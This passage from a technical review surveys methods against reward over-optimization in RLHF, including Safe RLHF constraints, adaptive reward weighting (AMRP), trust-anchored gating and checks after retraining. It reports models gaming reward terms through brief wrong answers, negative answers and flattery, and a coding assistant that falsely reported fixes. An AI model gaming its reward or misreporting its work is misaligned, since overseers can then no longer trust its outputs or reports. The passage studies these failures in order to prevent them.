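Here $f$ is the list of features that the network computes from a prompt and response, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and $\mathbf{a}$ holds the ratings. Both outputs are computed from the same features. A model trained only on choices can predict them from a vague feature such as "long and confident", but predicting correctness and verbosity separately requires features that distinguish the two. Reinforcement learning can then use the preference output alone.

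The gold score kept rising under SMORM in the test that ODIN failed. Joint training also raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average on RewardBench, a benchmark for preference models, from 64.2 to 71.0. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked less well. When Zhang and colleagues used that average to pick the best of many sampled responses, it did worse than an ordinary preference model because the attribute model was weak.

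They also prove that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average rating, provided the choices and ratings broadly agree. An average can still hide one bad attribute, and raters who enjoy flattery may reward it in both their choices and their ratings. A team trying to remove flattery therefore needs examples in which flattery varies independently of quality, such as two versions of an answer that differ only in a compliment.

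Some preference models judge ordinary responses well and fail only on the unusual ones that a policy learns to write. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired the policy's responses with the starting model's. Their preference model agreed with a gold model on 75.9 per cent of pairs when the policy's response used only tokens that were plausible given the preference data, and on 58.1 per cent otherwise. Their repair adds an output to the preference model that predicts the next token in the preference data. During reinforcement learning, any token that this output rules out gets the lowest possible value. The gold score then rose throughout training, while most of the other methods they tried eventually lowered it. This repair would not remove a bias towards flattery that is in the preference data.

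### Constraints instead of fixed weights

If a term is useful only up to a point, developers can limit its score instead of choosing a fixed weight. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies rewards built from several preference models. Each model has a "proxy point", a score beyond which increases no longer reflect better responses. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the correlation between the models strongly affects where these points lie. Their method adjusts each model's weight during training to keep its score from exceeding its proxy point, and one version searches for the points during a single run.

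Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, put the limit on harm. They train one preference model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Raters compare responses for harm and also label each one safe or unsafe. The labels place the boundary between safe and unsafe at a cost of zero, which comparisons alone could not do, so a threshold on this score avoids the arbitrary offset of ordinary preference models. Write $J_R$ for average helpfulness and $J_C$ for average cost plus an adjustable margin. The aim is to maximise $J_R$ while keeping $J_C \le 0$, which becomes

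$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Training alternates between the policy's parameters $\theta$ and the weight $\lambda$, known as a Lagrange multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that handle images, gives the update for the weight as

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a $J_C$ of 0.5 raises $\lambda$ to 1.05, and a $J_C$ of −0.5 lowers it to 0.95. The policy update divides both the reward and cost terms by $1+\lambda$, so cost gets half the total weight at $\lambda = 1$ and three quarters at $\lambda = 3$.

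Human evaluators judged the model Alpaca-7B more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports the same two improvements with preference models as judges.

Skalse and Abate proved that a fixed scalar reward generally cannot express "make the model safe enough, then as helpful as possible", but a constraint can. However, the changing weight can make training unstable. Suppose average safety has to be at least 5 in the earlier example with policies A and B. When the weight on safety is below 1, training selects the helpful policy A, which breaks the limit, so the weight rises. When the weight is above 1, training selects the safe policy B, and the weight falls again. Small steps or a KL penalty can help training settle on a mixture. Dai, Chen and colleagues observed instability when they tested the method of Moskovitz and colleagues with a single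 preference model. The constraint held the preference model's score near its limit, but the gold score kept changing, so a preference score at the right level did not guarantee good responses.

Safe RLHF's limit also applies only to the average cost. If half of the responses have a cost of −3 and half have a cost of +2, the average is −0.5, which meets the limit when no margin is added, even though half the responses are unsafe. The original aim was to keep every response's cost below zero, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors that guarantee the limit with high probability or constrain the whole distribution of costs.

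### Weights that follow each term's progress

AMRP, the method of Yuan and colleagues, adapts the weights without a limit for anyone to choose. It tracks each term's mean score $\mu_i$, standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and latest change $\Delta_i$, all smoothed over recent batches. With $\bar\mu$ for the average of the $K$ means, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the default weights are

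$$w_i = K\,\frac{U_i}{\sum_j U_j}, \qquad U_i = s\big(5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big)\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big)\, s\big(-5\Delta_i\big), \qquad s(z)=\ln(1+e^z)$$

The three factors of $U_i$ raise the weight of a term that scores below the others, varies a lot relative to its mean, or has stopped improving. Suppose 20 per cent of responses are correct, 90 per cent have the right format, 90 per cent meet the length limit, and none of these rates is changing. The weights are 2.73 for accuracy and 0.14 each for format and length. A correct answer that fails on format and length earns 2.73 points, compared with 0.27 for a wrong answer that passes both.

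In the earlier comparison on Qwen3-4B, AMRP raised average mathematics accuracy from 37.5 per cent under fixed equal weights to 60.7 per cent, but its format and length scores were 24 and 25 points lower. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long reasoning, so the model often reaches the token limit before closing the required tags. Trading formatting for accuracy is a poor choice for developers whose software cannot read badly formatted answers.

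Dropping any one of the three signals lowered accuracy to between 56 and 57 per cent, so all three contributed. The gain was smaller with the training algorithm PPO, from 54.3 to 57.8 per cent, because fixed weights had done less damage there. In question answering with citations, AMRP improved both terms, raising Qwen3-4B's correctness from 38.4 to 43.7 and its citation score from 63.7 to 74.6. In open-ended chat, the overall score rose only from 78.9 to 79.5, and the preference model that supplied the rewards also graded the answers, so this is weak evidence that they improved.

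AMRP assumes that a low score on any term is a problem. That assumption fails for Li and colleagues' faulty term, which rewards negative answers. Before training, their 1.7B model was correct 6.8 per cent of the time and gave a negative answer 0.7 per cent of the time. At these rates, AMRP's formula would give the negative-answer term 3.4 times the weight of correctness. Yuan and colleagues warn that AMRP does not validate the rewards, so a team should test each term before adapting its weight.

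### Giving credit only when the main term is satisfied

Trust-anchored gating (TAG), the repair that Li and colleagues propose, gives one term priority. That term, $R_a$, is called the anchor, and the other terms $R_k$ count only to the extent that the anchor is satisfied:

$$R_{\mathrm{TAG}} = R_a\,\frac{1+\sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1+\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The anchor is the term that drifts least when trained alone, which was correctness in all the experiments. With brevity as the only other term and $\lambda = 1$, the reward is $R_a(1+R_k)/2$.

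| Response | Average of the two rewards | TAG reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and brief | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct and brief | 1 | 1 |

The gate changes only the reward for a wrong but brief response. That response now gets the lowest possible score, so GRPO never gives it a positive advantage. If every response in a group is wrong, they all score zero and brevity has no effect. With a weighted sum, GRPO's standardisation would turn the differences in brevity within such a group into full-sized advantages.

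Theorem 2 applies this to the model with a useless, a short and a careful action. The careful action earns both rewards with probability $\eta$, and otherwise is correct with probability $\rho$. Its average TAG reward exceeds the short action's by

$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,\rho}{1+\lambda}$$

which is 0.405 for $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$. If $\eta$ is below 1 and $\rho$ and $\lambda$ are positive, the probability of the careful action tends to 1, under the same simplifying assumptions about training as in Theorem 1. The theorem needs correctness to be the anchor, and it covers only two yes-or-no rewards.

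In the brevity experiment on Qwen3-4B, TAG scored 0.581 on pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct. Training on correctness alone scored 0.634, and the equal-weight sum scored 0.220. TAG's responses averaged 175 tokens, compared with 310 for correctness alone. With the negative-answer term, TAG scored 0.632, almost the same as correctness alone. In the programming test, its pass@4 was 0.595, compared with 0.593, and its programs ran about 11 per cent faster.

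The gate did not stop the model from giving brief wrong answers. On the 4B model, the share of such answers was about 37 per cent, compared with 8 per cent after training on correctness alone. Rewarding brevity on correct answers probably also taught the model to write less on problems it could not solve. TAG also worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B, where the model trained with the brevity term got 62.7 per cent of answers right, close to the result for the equal-weight sum and about 14 points below training on correctness alone.

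A gate needs one term that should take priority, and there may be no such term when a reward combines helpfulness and safety. If helpfulness is the anchor, a safe refusal gets almost no reward, and if safety is the anchor, a useless refusal gets half of the maximum. Li and colleagues leave rewards with several primary terms, or none, to future work. The formula also fails if the anchor is a raw preference score that can be negative. With an anchor score of −1 and $\lambda = 1$, a brief response gets −1 and a long one gets −0.5, so the gate penalises brevity. Converting the score to the probability of beating a reference response avoids this.

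### Why the same repair works in one test and fails in another

Standardising each term separately and constraining a term both helped in the papers that proposed them, but failed in most of Li and colleagues' tests. The tests differed in several ways.

| Test | Reward terms | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ichihara and colleagues, translation | Accuracy and readability, both graded | Standardise each term (MO-GRPO) | Accuracy 0.66, compared with 0.60 under GRPO |
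| Yuan and colleagues, mathematics | Accuracy, format and a limit of 2,800 tokens | Standardise each term (GDPO) | 52.5% correct, compared with 37.5% under GRPO |
| Li and colleagues, hard mathematics, 4B | Correctness and a limit of 200 tokens | Standardise each term (MO-GRPO) | 20.2% correct, compared with 20.7% under GRPO |
| Dai, Pan and colleagues, chat | Helpfulness and harm, both graded | Keep average harm below a limit | Both improved |
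| Li and colleagues, hard mathematics, 4B | Correctness and a limit of 200 tokens | Keep at least half of responses brief | 20.6% correct |

Standardising corrects an imbalance in variance. That was the problem in translation, where readability varied more than accuracy, and the starting model already translated reasonably well. In Li and colleagues' mathematics test, the untrained 4B model was right about 5 per cent of the time, while a guess always earned the brevity reward. Standardising gave both terms equal influence but did not make the correctness reward easier to earn.

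Their three-action model predicts when MO-GRPO will protect the careful action in groups of eight. Protection requires both rewards to occur together at least 9 per cent of the time if $\rho$ is 0.95, and at least 49 per cent if $\rho$ is 0.8. At a $\rho$ of 0.75 or less, they found no protection even when the rewards occurred together 60 per cent of the time. After training on correctness alone, the 4B model was right half of the time but both right and brief only 12 per cent of the time, so the three-action model predicts the failure. Yuan and colleagues' test was easier because the starting accuracy was 55.9 per cent and the length limit was generous, but GDPO still left the model slightly less accurate than before training.

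The tests of constraints differ in which term they constrain. In Safe RLHF, Dai, Pan and colleagues limited harm, the outcome they most wanted to avoid. Li and colleagues set a minimum for brevity but none for correctness, so the constraint pushed the model towards guessing. A minimum for correctness would have raised the weight on correctness as accuracy fell. They did not test this, and the weight would have to rise before the model stopped writing out its reasoning. Their result is a reason to avoid constraining the easy term, but it is weak evidence about Safe RLHF.

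Standardising is a reasonable first choice for graded terms that differ mainly in scale. A constraint fits a term with a known acceptable level, and a gate fits a pass-or-fail requirement that no other term should outweigh.

### Checking the repair

If the aggregation rule was at fault, the team can check the new rule before any retraining by applying it to the old models' logged scores. For the 4B model trained on the equal-weight sum of correctness and brevity, the average TAG reward is 0.21, compared with 0.31 for the model trained on correctness alone. The old rule ranked the two models in the opposite order. If a preference model was at fault, the team can repeat the edit test on the retrained version with new prompts. The difference in score should be close to zero, with an interval narrow enough to rule out an effect that matters.

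After retraining, the team needs evidence that does not come from the repaired reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human judgements on new prompts, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Detecting rare behaviours requires large samples. If a behaviour does not appear in $n$ independent responses, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$, so a behaviour absent from 300 responses could still occur at a rate of 1 per cent.

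The sample should include conditions that the repair did not address. If OpenAI had checked for goblins only under the Nerdy personality, it would have missed them in GPT-5.5, which never launched with that setting. For the coding assistant that falsely reported fixes, the team could try other programming languages, tasks without tests, and requests for written reports. The team should also try tasks that seem to reward a false report, in case the repair changed only the model's predictions about what scores well.

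Training on the affected models' responses can bring the behaviour back after a successful repair, so the team should filter those responses out of the fine-tuning and preference data. It can then measure how often the new model shows the behaviour before reinforcement learning starts. If the rate is already high, the behaviour comes from the data or the starting model, and further changes to the reward would address the wrong source.

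A repaired reward may also have another weak term. When Li and colleagues trained models on correctness, brevity and negative answers together, the models exploited brevity first and negative answers later. With TAG, the 4B model's rate of negative answers stayed at 4 per cent. Its accuracy stayed at 45.2 per cent, about five points below the accuracy from training on correctness alone.

To catch the next exploited term, the team should keep logging every term's score and effective weight, and compare the model's accuracy with that of a model trained on the main term alone. If a term's score approaches its maximum while accuracy falls, the team should examine that term next. These checks have to continue until training ends, because a collapse can come late, as it did in the 30-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues rewarded for negative answers.
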